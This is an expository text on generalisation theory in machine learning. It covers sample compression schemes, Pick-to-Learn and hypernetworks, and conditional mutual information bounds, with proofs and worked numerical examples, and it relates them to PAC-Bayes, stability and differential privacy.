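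Their scheme also takes a vote. For any weighting of the training examples, some O(d) of them determine a classifier that is correct on at least two thirds of the total weight. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then gives a single probability distribution over such classifiers such that, for each training example, a randomly drawn classifier is correct with probability at least two thirds. Some sufficiently long list of draws therefore has a majority vote that is correct on every training example. The number of draws needed depends on the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension after inputs and classifiers swap roles. The dual VC dimension can be almost 2^(d+1), so the scheme's size is exponential in d.

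Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that O(d) examples suffice. Some classes need at least d, so this bound would be optimal up to a constant factor. In November 2026, Cai and colleagues proved that O(d² log² d) examples and a message of O(d log² d) bits are enough. AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof without hints, at a cost of about $344, and the human authors then simplified it. The new scheme uses most of the selected examples to divide the class into groups of classifiers that give the same labels to those examples. One classifier from each group takes part in a weighted vote, and O(d log d) labelled examples determine the weights. This construction avoids the dual VC dimension.

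The linear conjecture is still open, as Chernikov (2026) notes in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*. Chernikov proves that exponential size is enough even if the reconstructed model must belong to the class, a condition that a majority vote may not meet. *Dual VC Dimension Obstructs Sample Compression by Embeddings* (2024) shows that one strategy for proving the conjecture, embedding each class in a larger one known to have small schemes, cannot work in general because the larger class may need an exponentially larger VC dimension.

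These theorems don't give useful bounds for large neural networks. The VC dimension d of such a network can exceed its number of weights, so a scheme of size d² log² d would need far more examples than the training set contains.

### Building a scheme for a neural network

Every example can influence the weights when a network trains on the whole training set, so ordinary training has no small scheme by default. *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) notes that deep networks had no sample compression scheme at all until recently. Pick-to-Learn, a method by Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti, creates one by adding an outer loop to any training algorithm. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) describes the procedure:

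1. Start with a network that doesn't depend on the training data, and an empty selection.
2. Test the network on all the training examples and add the one with the largest loss to the selection.
3. Train the network on the selection only.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network is right on every unselected example. In practice, the loop stops when the largest loss on these examples is below ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which means that the network gives every right label a probability above one half.

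The reconstruction map runs the same procedure on the selected examples, with the same random seed. The scheme is stable because deleting unselected examples never changes which example has the largest loss at any step.

Stability matters more here than in the earlier example, because networks often need a large share of the data. If Pick-to-Learn selects 7,200 of 36,000 images, the union bound over all subsets limits the error to about 47% at 95% confidence, while Campi and Garatti's bound gives about 21%, slightly more than the 20% of images selected. On images with random ten-class labels, every classifier has a population risk of 90%, so the procedure would almost always have to select nearly 90% of the images or more.

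Bazinet and colleagues compared Pick-to-Learn with coreset methods, which use other rules to select representative or difficult training examples. The table gives their disagreement bounds for ordinary networks at 99% confidence, using networks trained on the selected examples as surrogates.

| How the surrogate's training examples were chosen | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-to-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
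| Best non-random coreset method | 21.5% | 81.7% |
| At random | 1.8% | 17.4% |

Pick-to-Learn produced more complex models than the coreset methods, but its bounds were lower because they use stability. For the log loss, both approaches had the same kind of bound, and Pick-to-Learn did worst, with a bound on CIFAR-10 of 7.5 nats out of a possible 9.2. Random selection gave the lowest bounds because it ignores the data, so the unselected examples are an ordinary test set and no union bound over subsets is necessary. Pick-to-Learn certifies a network without a held-out set for the surrogate, but on CIFAR-10 its bound is about ten times the ordinary network's test error of 5.8%.

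Leblanc and colleagues keep the selection small by learning the reconstruction map from other tasks. They use a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. For each new task, one part selects a fixed number of training examples, another can write a short message, and a third turns both into the weights of a classifier. The bound is valid because the reconstruction map is fixed before the hypernetwork receives any data from the new task. If the classifier makes no training errors, a selection of three examples and a 64-bit message would limit its error, at 95% confidence, to 3.4% when the new task has 2,000 examples and to 31% when it has 200.

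In a test on artificial data, each task was to separate two interleaved half-circles of points that had been randomly rotated, shifted and rescaled. Three selected points were enough for almost perfect classification. On tasks that required distinguishing two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-100 images, most of the hypernetworks had informative bounds and test errors competitive with those of earlier PAC-Bayes methods, whose bounds were uninformative.

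The hypernetworks also had lower bounds than the earlier methods on versions of MNIST that differed only in the positions of some pixels. But a hypernetwork that produced the same classifier whatever the new data did about as well. As with learned priors, the low bounds on those tasks mostly reflect earlier learning.

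## Conditional mutual information: definition, proof and meaning

With the prior that is best on average, the KL divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound averages to I(W;S), the mutual information between the trained model W and the training set S. The result is a bound with no prior left to choose. For a loss between 0 and 1,

|average generalisation gap| ≤ √(I(W;S) / 2n),

with the information in nats. Daniel Russo and James Zou introduced bounds of this kind in *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015), for analysts who look at their data before deciding which statistic to report. Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky extended them to learning algorithms in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017).

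The mutual information is at most the model's description length, so for a model described in 8,000 bits and trained on 50,000 examples, the limit on the average gap is 24 percentage points, about the same as under the Occam bound. The mutual information can also be small for a model with a long description, for instance if most of the description is noise unrelated to the data.

### Infinite information from one example

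The algorithm discussed earlier sets a threshold at the smallest training example labelled "yes". If the inputs come from a continuous distribution, the threshold matches one training example to infinitely many digits, so I(W;S) is infinite and the mutual information bound is vacuous. Yet this algorithm is a stable compression scheme of size one, so its average risk is at most 1/(n + 1).

Hellström describes a partial remedy by Bu and colleagues, who measure the information that the model gives about each training example separately. This works for the average of 100 draws from a normal distribution, which has infinite mutual information with the whole sample but only about 0.005 nats with any one draw. It does not work for the threshold algorithm, because the threshold equals any given example with positive probability. That probability would be zero if the two were independent continuous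 quantities, so even the information about one example is infinite.

A better threshold algorithm cannot avoid the problem in general. Steinke and Zakynthinou report that Bassily, Moran and colleagues proved a lower bound for learners that return a threshold and make no training errors. For every such learner, some distribution makes the mutual information at least of order (log log N)/n², where N is the number of possible inputs. This bound grows extremely slowly with N but is infinite for real-valued inputs. Linear classifiers and neural networks can represent thresholds, so the result extends to them.

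In 2020, Livni and Moran found a similar obstacle for PAC-Bayes bounds. It also applies to algorithms that add noise to their output. According to Grünwald and colleagues, there is a class of finite VC dimension on which every algorithm fails for some distribution, even though some classifier in the class makes no errors on that distribution. Either the algorithm's risk exceeds 25%, or the KL divergence of its output distribution from every prior is arbitrarily large. This holds even if the prior can depend on the data distribution.

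### Pairs of examples and a selector

Steinke and Zakynthinou avoid infinite values by supposing that an observer already knows the candidate examples and only has to find out which ones the algorithm trained on. Their construction has four steps:

1. Draw n pairs of examples independently from the data distribution. These 2n examples form the supersample Z.
2. Flip a fair coin for each pair. The n results form the selector U.
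3. Train on the member of each pair that the coin picks. The other members are the ghost examples.
4. Show the observer the supersample and the trained model W, and measure how much the model reveals about U.

The ghost examples exist only in the analysis, so nobody has to collect them for the theorems to hold.

Suppose n = 3, the correct label is "yes" for numbers above 50, and the pairs are (12, 71), (64, 35) and (88, 55). A selector digit of 0 picks the left member of a pair, and 1 picks the right. The table shows what the threshold algorithm returns for each of the eight selectors.

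| Selector | Training examples | Threshold | Ghost examples misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 12, 64, 88 | 64 | 1 |
| 001 | 12, 64, 55 | 55 | 0 |
| 010 | 12, 35, 88 | 88 | 3 |
| 011 | 12, 35, 55 | 55 | 0 |
| 100 | 71, 64, 88 | 64 | 1 |
| 101 | 71, 64, 55 | 55 | 0 |
| 110 | 71, 35, 88 | 71 | 2 |
| 111 | 71, 35, 55 | 55 | 0 |

Before seeing the model, the observer has 3 bits of uncertainty about the selector. A threshold of 55 leaves four possible selectors, or 2 bits, and a threshold of 64 leaves two, or 1 bit. A threshold of 71 or 88 identifies the selector. On average 1.25 bits of uncertainty remain, so the observer learns 1.75 bits about the selector from the model.

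Conditional mutual information is the average of this quantity over supersamples:

CMI = I(W; U | Z).

Steinke and Zakynthinou also define a distribution-free version, which uses the worst-case supersample instead of averaging over supersamples. For the threshold algorithm, this version is below 2 bits for any number of examples, although the ordinary mutual information is infinite.

CMI lies between 0 and n bits because a model can reveal at most the selector's n fair coin flips. It is 0 for an algorithm that ignores its data and n bits for one that outputs its whole training set. An algorithm that outputs only its first k training examples has a CMI of k bits, because each example reveals one coin flip, regardless of how many digits it has. If the algorithm chooses which examples to output after looking at all of them, the choice also carries information. In the worked case, the model reveals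 only one training example, but the observer also learns that no smaller "yes" number was in the training set.

CMI never exceeds the ordinary mutual information. Hellström and Durisi (2020), in *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density*, split the latter into two parts:

I(W;S) = I(W;Z) + CMI.

The first part is the information the model contains about the supersample as a whole, which can be infinite. The CMI bound leaves this part out, but its constant under the square root is four times larger, so it is tighter than the mutual-information bound only if I(W;Z) is more than four times the CMI. If we know only that a model fits into 8,000 bits, the CMI bound limits the gap to 47 percentage points, while the mutual-information bound limits it to 24.

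### Guessing who was in the training set

CMI measures how well an observer can answer a membership question: which example of each pair did the algorithm train on? A simple strategy is to pick the one on which the model has the lower loss and to toss a coin if the losses are equal. When the loss is the error rate, the share of correct guesses is exactly

1/2 + (generalisation gap)/2.

When Zhang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on the true labels, the gap was 14 percentage points, so this observer would be right 57% of the time. When they trained it on random labels, the gap was 90 points, so the observer would be right 95% of the time.

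Guessing a fair coin flip correctly with probability a requires at least 1 − H(a) bits of information about it, where H(a) is again the entropy of a biased coin. A gap of g therefore requires a CMI of at least g²/2 nats per pair, so the gap is at most √(2 CMI/n).

This argument uses only the information about each coin flip separately, which can be less than the CMI. Suppose a model reveals only whether the number of ones in the selector is odd or even. Its CMI is 1 bit, but for two or more pairs it gives no information about any single flip, so membership guesses based on it do no better than chance. In 2020 Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues used this difference to derive a tighter bound that adds up the contributions of the individual pairs. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026) gives bounds for an observer who knows only a single element of the supersample,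 which are tighter still in some examples.

### The proof, line by line

Steinke and Zakynthinou's proof covers every loss function with values between 0 and 1. For a model w and selector u, let g(w, u) be the model's average loss on the ghost examples minus its average loss on the training examples.

1. The ghost examples are fresh for the trained model, so its expected loss on them is the expected population risk. The expected generalisation gap is therefore E[g(W, U)].
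2. Fix the supersample, and let U′ be a second selector, independent of the model. The change-of-measure inequality from the PAC-Bayes proof applies here, with the true pair (W, U) taking the place of the posterior and the independent pair (W, U′) that of the prior. The KL divergence between the two is the mutual information I(W;U) for this supersample. For every t > 0,

   t · E[g(W, U)] ≤ I(W;U) + ln E[exp(t · g(W, U′))].

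3. Let dᵢ be the difference between the model's losses on the two members of pair i. Under the independent selector, this pair adds dᵢ/n or −dᵢ/n to g, with equal probability. The average of exp(tdᵢ/n) and exp(−tdᵢ/n) is at most exp(t²dᵢ²/2n²), which is at most exp(t²/2n²) because dᵢ lies between −1 and 1.
4. The coin flips are independent, so the factors for the n pairs multiply. The logarithm in step 2 is therefore at most t²/2n.
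5. Averaging over supersamples and dividing by t limits the expected gap to CMI/t + t/2n.
6. Setting t = √(2n · CMI) makes the two terms equal, and their sum is √(2 CMI/n).

The same steps with −g in place of g limit the gap in the other direction, so

|average generalisation gap| ≤ √(2 CMI / n).

The proof depends on the algorithm only in step 2, through the information the algorithm reveals, and on the loss only through the differences dᵢ. For unbounded losses, Steinke and Zakynthinou take the largest difference any model can have between its losses on two random examples, square it, average over such pairs, and multiply the CMI by the result.

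### Sharper limits when the training error is small

The gap can average zero even when it is large and positive on some training sets and large and negative on others. Steinke and Zakynthinou therefore also bound the average squared gap, in which positive and negative gaps cannot cancel. Two further bounds apply directly to the population risk and are much tighter when the training error is low. The table shows when each bound is non-vacuous, and its value for 50,000 examples, a CMI of 500 bits (347 nats) and no training errors. The formulas use nats, and R̂ is the average empirical risk.

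| Quantity | Upper limit | Non-vacuous if CMI is below | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | √(2 CMI/n) | n/2 nats (0.72n bits) | 11.8 points |
| Average squared gap | (3 CMI + ln 3)/n | about n/3 nats (0.48n bits) | 0.021 (root: 14.4 points) |
| Average risk | 2R̂ + 3 CMI/n | (1 − 2R̂)n/3 nats | 2.1% |
| Average risk if R̂ = 0 | CMI/(n ln 2) | n ln 2 nats (n bits) | 1.0% |

The constant 3 in the second row is a convenient choice. With the best constants for a given n, that bound is non-vacuous when the CMI is below a threshold of nearly n/2 nats.

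The last bound is the CMI in bits divided by the number of examples. For the error rate, the bound holds because the model is right on every training example, so if it is wrong on one member of a pair, that member must be the ghost, and the observer learns one bit. The share of pairs where this happens equals the population risk R, so the CMI is at least nR bits. In the worked case, the model misclassifies 29% of the ghost examples on average, and the bound for that supersample is 1.75/3, or 58%.

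The inequality also gives a lower bound on the CMI of a real network. If the CIFAR-10 network with true labels is typical of its training procedure, its test error of 14% implies a CMI of at least 7,000 bits. For random labels, the CMI must be at least 45,000 bits, out of a possible 50,000. Because CMI cannot exceed the entropy of the model, the inequality also strengthens the converse that Zhou and colleagues proved with the same coin flips. For zero training error and a risk of 90%, the entropy must be at least 0.9 bits per training example, up from 0.76 in their result.

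The limits in the last two rows shrink in proportion to CMI/n, but they need a low training error. Grünwald and colleagues obtain the same rate for some noisy problems. If the labels come from the best classifier in the class and random noise flips each with the same probability, the average gap of an algorithm that minimises training error is at most of order CMI/n, apart from very slowly growing factors. The same holds for bounded squared error. In general the rate is (CMI/n)^γ, where γ is between 1/2 and 1 and depends on how quickly a model's losses become similar to those of the best model as its risk approaches the best model's risk.

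### Rare failures and repeated use

Suppose an algorithm returns a perfect classifier in 99% of runs. In the other 1%, it returns one that memorises the training set and gives a wrong answer on every other input. With 50,000 examples, the algorithm's CMI is about 1% of 50,000 bits, or 500 bits. Its average risk of 1% equals the limit in the last row of the table, so that limit can't be improved. But 1% of runs still return a classifier with a risk of 100%.

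Steinke and Zakynthinou point out that an algorithm that overfits completely with probability p has a CMI of about pn. A small CMI therefore cannot rule out failures with a probability of about CMI/n. They add that users can almost always reduce the failure probability by repetition, and that many algorithms have high-probability guarantees for other reasons.

Ordinary mutual information has the same weakness, according to *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). An event that would have a probability of 2^(−100) if the model were independent of the data can have a probability as high as 5% when they share just 10 bits of mutual information.

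CMI also has a limitation when several analyses use the same data. If the analyses run separately, the CMI of their combined results is at most the sum of their individual CMIs, and further processing of a result without the data never increases its CMI. The bound on combined results can fail if a later analysis depends on an earlier result. For example, suppose one algorithm outputs its first training example, which gives it a CMI of 1 bit. A second algorithm takes a number as an additional input and outputs the entire training set if the number equals the first training example, and nothing otherwise. For continuous data and any number fixed in advance, the second algorithm almost never outputs anything, so its CMI is zero. But if it receives the first algorithm's output, it outputs the entire training set, and the CMI is n bits.

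Russo and Zou's mutual information does add up over such adaptive steps, so an analyst can set a limit on the total in advance and divide it among the steps. In this example, however, the mutual information of the first step alone is infinite. Steinke and Zakynthinou propose universal CMI, which takes the worst case over supersamples and selector distributions and also adds up over adaptive steps. The second algorithm has a large universal CMI on its own, because some selector distributions make its input match the first training example every time.

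The supersample also assumes independent examples. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) adapts it to data that a learner collects step by step by replacing the single selector with a sequence of selectors that can depend on the history.

### High-probability versions

One can convert CMI into a guarantee for a single training set with Markov's inequality, but the cost is high. Hellström and Durisi derive a bound of this kind for the average over the models that a randomised algorithm returns from the drawn training set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss on the ghost examples exceeds the training loss by at most

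√((2/n) · (2 CMI/δ + ln(2/δ))).

With 50,000 examples, a CMI of 500 bits and δ = 0.05, this limit is 74 percentage points, while the limit on the average gap is 11.8 points.

A bound in which δ appears only through ln(1/δ) needs a quantity that is more sensitive to rare events. Hellström and Durisi use conditional maximal leakage. For an algorithm without randomness of its own, it is the logarithm of the largest number of different models that the algorithm can return from one supersample. In the worked case there are four possible thresholds, so the leakage for that supersample is 2 bits, slightly more than the 1.75 bits of mutual information. With λ for the leakage in nats, the bound for a single model from a single training run is

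√((2/n) · (λ + 2 ln(2/δ))).

For a leakage of 500 bits, this is 12.3 percentage points even at a failure probability of one in a million. Replacing the ghost loss with the population risk adds roughly one more point, by Hoeffding's inequality. But the leakage can be far larger than the CMI. The algorithm that returns a lookup table 1% of the time has a CMI of about 500 bits but a leakage of 49,993 bits.

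α-mutual information is a family of measures between these two extremes. It equals ordinary mutual information at α = 1 and maximal leakage as α goes to infinity. Hellström presents an unconditional bound whose confidence term is ln(1/δ) multiplied by α/(α − 1). This factor is 2 at α = 2 and 101 at α = 1.01, and the bound is vacuous at α = 1. Hellström and Durisi prove bounds with conditional versions of these measures.

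They also proposed tighter bounds that use the KL divergence for the actual training set instead of its average. *Corrections to "Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density"* identifies an error in the proof of these bounds. The proof optimised a parameter separately for each dataset, but the inequality holds only for a parameter fixed in advance. Fixing the error loosens the bounds only slightly. In the corresponding PAC-Bayes bound in Hellström's thesis, the confidence term grows by about half of ln n, or 5.4 nats for 50,000 examples.

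Grünwald and colleagues derive the average and high-probability guarantees from a single inequality, E[exp(η(X − Y))] ≤ 1. It implies that X is at most Y on average, and that X is at most Y + ln(1/δ)/η with probability at least 1 − δ. In their bound, X contains the gap, and Y contains a KL divergence averaged over the ghost examples but not over the training set. Anyone who can bound this divergence for the actual training set therefore gets a high-probability guarantee without applying Markov's inequality to the CMI.

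Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) give the most recent general method in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities*. They compare the probability p of a large generalisation gap with the probability q of the same event if the model were independent of the data. By the data-processing inequality, recording only whether the event happened cannot increase the divergence between the actual case and the independent one. The divergence between a coin with probability p and one with probability q is therefore at most the full divergence, and solving for p gives a bound. They prove that no better bound on p follows from the divergence and q alone.

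In the supersample setting, the full KL divergence is the CMI, and q is at most exp(−nε²/2) for a gap of more than ε between ghost and training loss. The method then gives, in a slightly simplified form,

p ≤ (CMI + ln 2) / (nε²/2).

With 50,000 examples and a CMI of 500 bits, a gap of more than 50 points has a probability of at most 5.6%. The bound on the squared gap gives 8.3% for the same event. Liu and colleagues also prove a new inequality that works directly with the model's distribution:

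p ≤ γq + E_γ.

Here γ is any number fixed in advance, and E_γ measures how far the joint probabilities of model and data exceed γ times their values under independence. For the algorithm that returns a lookup table 1% of the time, the bound is the true failure probability, 1%, plus a negligible term.

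## How compression, PAC-Bayes, stability and privacy lead to the same quantity

Steinke and Zakynthinou introduced CMI partly to connect methods of proving generalisation that had developed separately and were hard to combine. They show that a small sample compression scheme, a low VC dimension or differential privacy can each limit an algorithm's CMI, and so its generalisation gap. Most of the proofs either count the models that the algorithm can return from a single supersample, or limit how much information the model provides about one coin flip when all the others are known.

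### Counting the possible models

Like ordinary mutual information, CMI is at most the entropy of the model W, and so at most the average length of a code for it:

CMI ≤ H(W|Z) ≤ H(W) ≤ L ln 2,

where L is the average length in bits of a prefix code for the model, and the other quantities are in nats. Every short description therefore implies a small CMI. The resulting bound on the test error is weaker than the Occam bound. For a model with an 8,000-bit description and no errors on 50,000 training examples, CMI limits the average risk to 16%, while the Occam bound limits the risk to 11% with 95% confidence.

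The entropy can be far smaller than the code length if the algorithm almost always returns the same model. In an example from Steinke and Zakynthinou, each input is a string of d random bits, labelled by whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even. Naming one of the 2^d possible rules takes d bits. But each wrong rule fits all n training examples with probability 2^(−n), so a learner with many more than d examples nearly always finds the right one. The learner's CMI is at most about 2^(d−n) · (n ln 2 + 1). For 20-bit inputs and 40 examples, this is less than 0.00003 nats.

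For a sample compression scheme, the model depends only on which k of the 2n examples in the supersample the selection map kept. There are at most (2n)^k possibilities, so

CMI ≤ k ln(2n).

With 10,000 training examples and k = 50, the limit is 495 nats. If the model makes no training errors, its average risk is at most 7.1%, compared with the direct bound of 3.2% at 95% confidence. Part of the difference arises because (2n)^k counts each set of 50 examples once for every ordering. Counting each set once lowers the limit to 347 nats and the risk bound to 5.0%. The rest of the difference comes from choosing among twice as many examples and from the factor 1/ln 2 in the CMI bound.

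Counting also works for a class of classifiers with VC dimension d, if the algorithm breaks ties consistently. Suppose it arranges all the classifiers in a fixed order and returns the first one with the fewest training errors. The labels that this classifier gives to the 2n inputs in the supersample then identify it, because any earlier classifier with the same labels would have made the same training errors and won the tie. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the class can label 2n inputs in at most e²n^d ways, so

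CMI ≤ d ln n + 2.

Other ways of breaking ties can give almost the maximum CMI. Thresholds on the number line have a VC dimension of only 1, but any threshold between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one fits the training data. An algorithm could pick a threshold whose later digits encode the entire training set. It would predict as well as any other threshold learner, yet its CMI would be close to n bits.

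Steinke and Zakynthinou define evaluated CMI to compare CMI with a kind of stability that concerns only the loss. The observer sees the model's losses on the 2n examples but not the model itself, so digits that do not change the losses reveal nothing. By the data-processing inequality, evaluated CMI never exceeds ordinary CMI. Haghifam and colleagues prove that evaluated CMI is at most d ln(6n) for every algorithm that returns classifiers from the class, including the one that hides its training set in the digits. For thresholds with 10,000 examples, this bound is 11 nats. If a model has no training errors, the bound of CMI/(n ln 2) on its error rate still holds when evaluated CMI replaces CMI, because the proof uses only the losses. Unlike a bound on ordinary CMI, however, a bound on evaluated CMI applies to only one loss function.

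### One coin flip at a time

The bounds for compression schemes and VC classes both contain ln n, which can be removed by analysing each coin flip separately. Because the flips are independent, the CMI is at most the sum, over all pairs, of the information the model gives about that pair's flip to an observer who knows the other n − 1 flips. For this observer, there are only two possible training sets, which differ in one example. If the algorithm returns the same model from both, the model gives no information about the flip.

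Haghifam and colleagues apply this argument to stable compression schemes. Merge the two possible training sets into one set of n + 1 examples. If the selection map picks neither of the two examples that differ, stability guarantees that both training sets lead to the same model. The chance that it picks at least one of them is at most 2k/(n + 1), and in that case the model reveals at most 1 bit. Adding up the n pairs gives

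CMI ≤ 2k bits, or 2k ln 2 nats.

In the running example, this is 100 bits, and the bound on the average risk falls from 7.1% to 1.0%. The direct leave-one-out argument gives 0.5%. For compression schemes in general, the factor ln n cannot be removed, because a smaller CMI would imply a lower risk than some unstable schemes have.

A randomised algorithm may return the same model from both training sets only some of the time. An algorithm is δ-TV stable (TV stands for total variation) if replacing one training example changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most δ. We can then link the randomness of the two runs so that they return the same model with probability at least 1 − δ. The model reveals at most δ bits about each flip, and the CMI is at most δn bits. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove a slightly weaker limit of δn nats. The bound of δn bits is exact for an algorithm that returns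 one training example chosen at random. For this algorithm, δ is 1/n and the CMI is 1 bit, but the ordinary mutual information is infinite if the data are continuous.

Differential privacy is a stricter requirement, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. An algorithm A is ε-differentially private if

P(A(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(A(S′) ∈ E)

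for every set of outputs E and all training sets S and S′ that differ in one example. At ε = 0.1, replacing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.105. The KL divergence between the outputs from S and S′ is then at most ε²/2 nats, and the information about a single coin flip cannot exceed this. The total is

CMI ≤ ε²n/2 nats,

so the average gap is at most ε, or 10 percentage points at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1 the bound is vacuous. More generally, if the KL divergence between the outputs from any two such training sets is at most κ, the CMI is at most κn. Approximate differential privacy, which allows a small additional difference in probability, implies TV stability and so also limits the CMI.

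Bounds obtained through CMI can be numerically looser than those from a direct analysis, although Steinke and Zakynthinou write that the two are essentially the same. If an algorithm is δ-TV stable with δ = 1%, replacing an example changes its expected loss by at most one percentage point, so the average generalisation gap is at most one point, while the square-root CMI bound gives 11.8 points. If the training error is zero, both routes limit the average risk to 1%. For differential privacy, the direct argument shows that the average population risk is at most e^ε times the average training risk. At ε = 0.1 and a training error of 5%, this limits the gap to about half a point, compared with ten points from the square-root CMI bound.

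Privacy also holds, with a larger ε, for a sequence of private analyses of the same data, even if each one depends on earlier results. Ordinary CMI has no such property. Universal CMI does add up over adaptive steps, but it is harder to bound. Steinke and Zakynthinou show only that it is at most εn nats for an ε-private algorithm, which is 20 times the bound on ordinary CMI at ε = 0.1. They also sketch an example to show that little improvement is possible. Universal CMI allows any distribution of selectors, so suppose the selector is always a codeword of an error-correcting code whose codewords differ from each other in many positions. A private algorithm can then identify the codeword, and so reveal nearly n bits, because replacing one example still leaves the right codeword much closer to the data than any other.

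### A prior that sees the supersample

Grünwald and colleagues prove PAC-Bayes bounds with priors that may depend on the whole supersample, but not on which member of each pair the algorithm trained on. The proof follows that of the CMI bound. Such a prior P is independent of the coin flips, so it can take the place of the independent pair in the change-of-measure inequality. For any posterior Q, the average gap is then at most

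√(2E[KL(Q‖P)]/n),

where E averages over all the data.

The best prior for a given supersample is the average of the posteriors over all 2^n selectors. With this choice, the expected KL divergence equals the CMI, and the limit becomes the CMI bound. In the earlier example with three pairs of numbers, four of the eight selectors lead to a threshold of 55, two lead to 64, one leads to 71 and one leads to 88, so the best prior gives these thresholds probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Coding them takes 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits respectively. The average length is 1.75 bits, which is the CMI for that supersample.

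This kind of prior removes the need to add noise to continuous weights. A deterministic algorithm can return at most 2^n models from one supersample, so a prior that gives each the same probability has a KL divergence of at most n ln 2 nats. That is too large to be useful, but it shrinks when the algorithm has more structure. For a compression scheme, the prior can assign equal probability to the models rebuilt from each possible choice of k examples, so the divergence is at most k ln(2n) for every training set, not just on average. Markov's inequality can therefore replace the average over the data in the proof, giving a high-probability bound that depends on δ only through ln(1/δ).

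### Faster rates

The square root arises because the proof allows the losses on the two members of every pair to differ by as much as 1. Grünwald and colleagues subtract the loss of the best model in the class, f*, from the loss of the learned model. If the two models nearly always agree, most of these differences are zero. The Bernstein condition makes this precise. It requires a constant B and an exponent β between 0 and 1 such that every model f in the class satisfies

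E[(ℓ(f) − ℓ(f*))²] ≤ B · (R(f) − R(f*))^β,

where ℓ is the loss on a fresh example and R is the population risk. The complexity term in the bound then shrinks like (KL/n)^(1/(2−β)).

Losses between 0 and 1 always satisfy the condition with β = 0, which gives the square root of KL/n. Bounded squared error and labels with random noise satisfy it with β = 1, which gives KL/n. For example, if noise flips 10% of the labels, a model that disagrees with f* on 8% of inputs has an excess risk of 0.8 × 8% = 6.4%, so B is 1/0.8, or 1.25. The proof uses the squared differences only on the ghost examples. Because the model never saw these examples, the condition limits the average squared difference to a multiple of the excess risk, which the proof can move to the other side of the inequality.

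The average gap can shrink faster than 1/√n without contradicting the central limit theorem. The training error of a single fixed model fluctuates by about 1/√n, but these fluctuations cancel in the average. The high-probability version still has a term of order 1/√n, but the KL divergence does not multiply it.

The constants make the faster rate hard to use. In the noisy-label example with 50,000 training examples, if the algorithm minimises training error, the theorem bounds its average gap by about 72 · (CMI + 2.3)/n. This bound is smaller than √(2 CMI/n) only if the CMI is below about 14 nats.

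### When only the loss is stable

An algorithm has uniform stability γ if replacing one training example never changes the model's loss on any example by more than γ. Uniform stability does not limit the CMI, because the weights can still identify the training set. Suppose an algorithm returns the average of n numbers drawn from a continuous distribution between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared distance. Replacing one number moves the average by at most 1/n and the loss by at most 2/n. But with probability 1, only one selection has this exact average, so an observer who knows the 2n numbers from which the training set was selected can identify it. The CMI is therefore n bits, the highest possible value. Evaluated CMI is just as large here because the exact losses reveal the average.

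Steinke and Zakynthinou repair this by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the model's loss on every example. As the coin flips vary, the variance of each of the 2n original losses is at most γ²n/2. The noise hides variation of this size, and the evaluated CMI of the noisy losses is at most

γ²n²/(2σ²) nats.

More noise lowers this limit but moves the noisy losses further from the true ones. With the best σ, the average squared gap is at most of order γ + 1/n. A direct analysis by Feldman and Vondrák gives 16γ² + 2/n, which is much better when γ is well above 1/n. For 10,000 examples and γ = 0.01, the direct bound gives a typical gap of about 4 percentage points, while the CMI bound gives a constant times 10 points. Uniform stability also gives high-probability bounds, which a limit on evaluated CMI does not.

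Wang and Mao (2023), in *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, keep the stability parameter as a factor in the bound. Their proof compares the losses of two models on the same example, where one model's training set includes the example and the other's has a replacement for it. The losses differ by at most γ, so γ takes the place of the range of the loss. For a deterministic algorithm,

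|average gap| ≤ γ√2 · (average of √I(W;Zᵢ) over the training examples Zᵢ).

In a version based on CMI, the observer sees both models and the example, and must say which model was trained on it. The answer carries at most ln 2 nats of information, so this bound never exceeds 1.18γ. The bound is lower if the two models are hard to tell apart.

Wang and Mao illustrate the benefit with gradient descent on vectors with 2n² entries, all 0 except for a 1 in a random position. The nonzero weights of the trained model show which positions occurred in the training set, so the information about each example does not fall as n grows, and earlier information-theoretic bounds do not approach zero. But the stability parameter falls in proportion to 1/√n, and so does the combined bound.

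In another example, the data are copies of one vector with a random sign, and the algorithm returns the point with the lowest training loss in a ball. The majority sign determines this point. One data point can reverse a narrow majority, so γ does not shrink. But the model contains at most about 1 bit of information, and the combined bound matches the true gap up to a constant factor.

Neither version of the stability argument helps much with classifiers that fit all their training data. If such a classifier gets a new input wrong, retraining it with that input in place of a training example changes its loss on the input from 1 to 0. Under the 0–1 loss, γ is therefore 1 unless the classifier is perfect. Wang and Mao note this conflict between fitting and stability and, because modern networks often reach zero training error, question whether information-theoretic bounds need stability in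 deep learning.

### How far the unification goes

Guarantees of different kinds can be combined once each is expressed as a bound on CMI. Suppose an analyst trains an SVM with at most 50 support vectors on 10,000 examples and separately computes a private statistic with ε = 0.1 from the same data. The CMI is at most 69 nats for the SVM and 50 nats for the statistic. Anything the analyst derives from the two results without returning to the data has a CMI of at most 119 nats, so a model chosen this way has an average gap of at most about 15 percentage points. CMI bounds also cover performance measures that are not averages over single examples. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove a bound for the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

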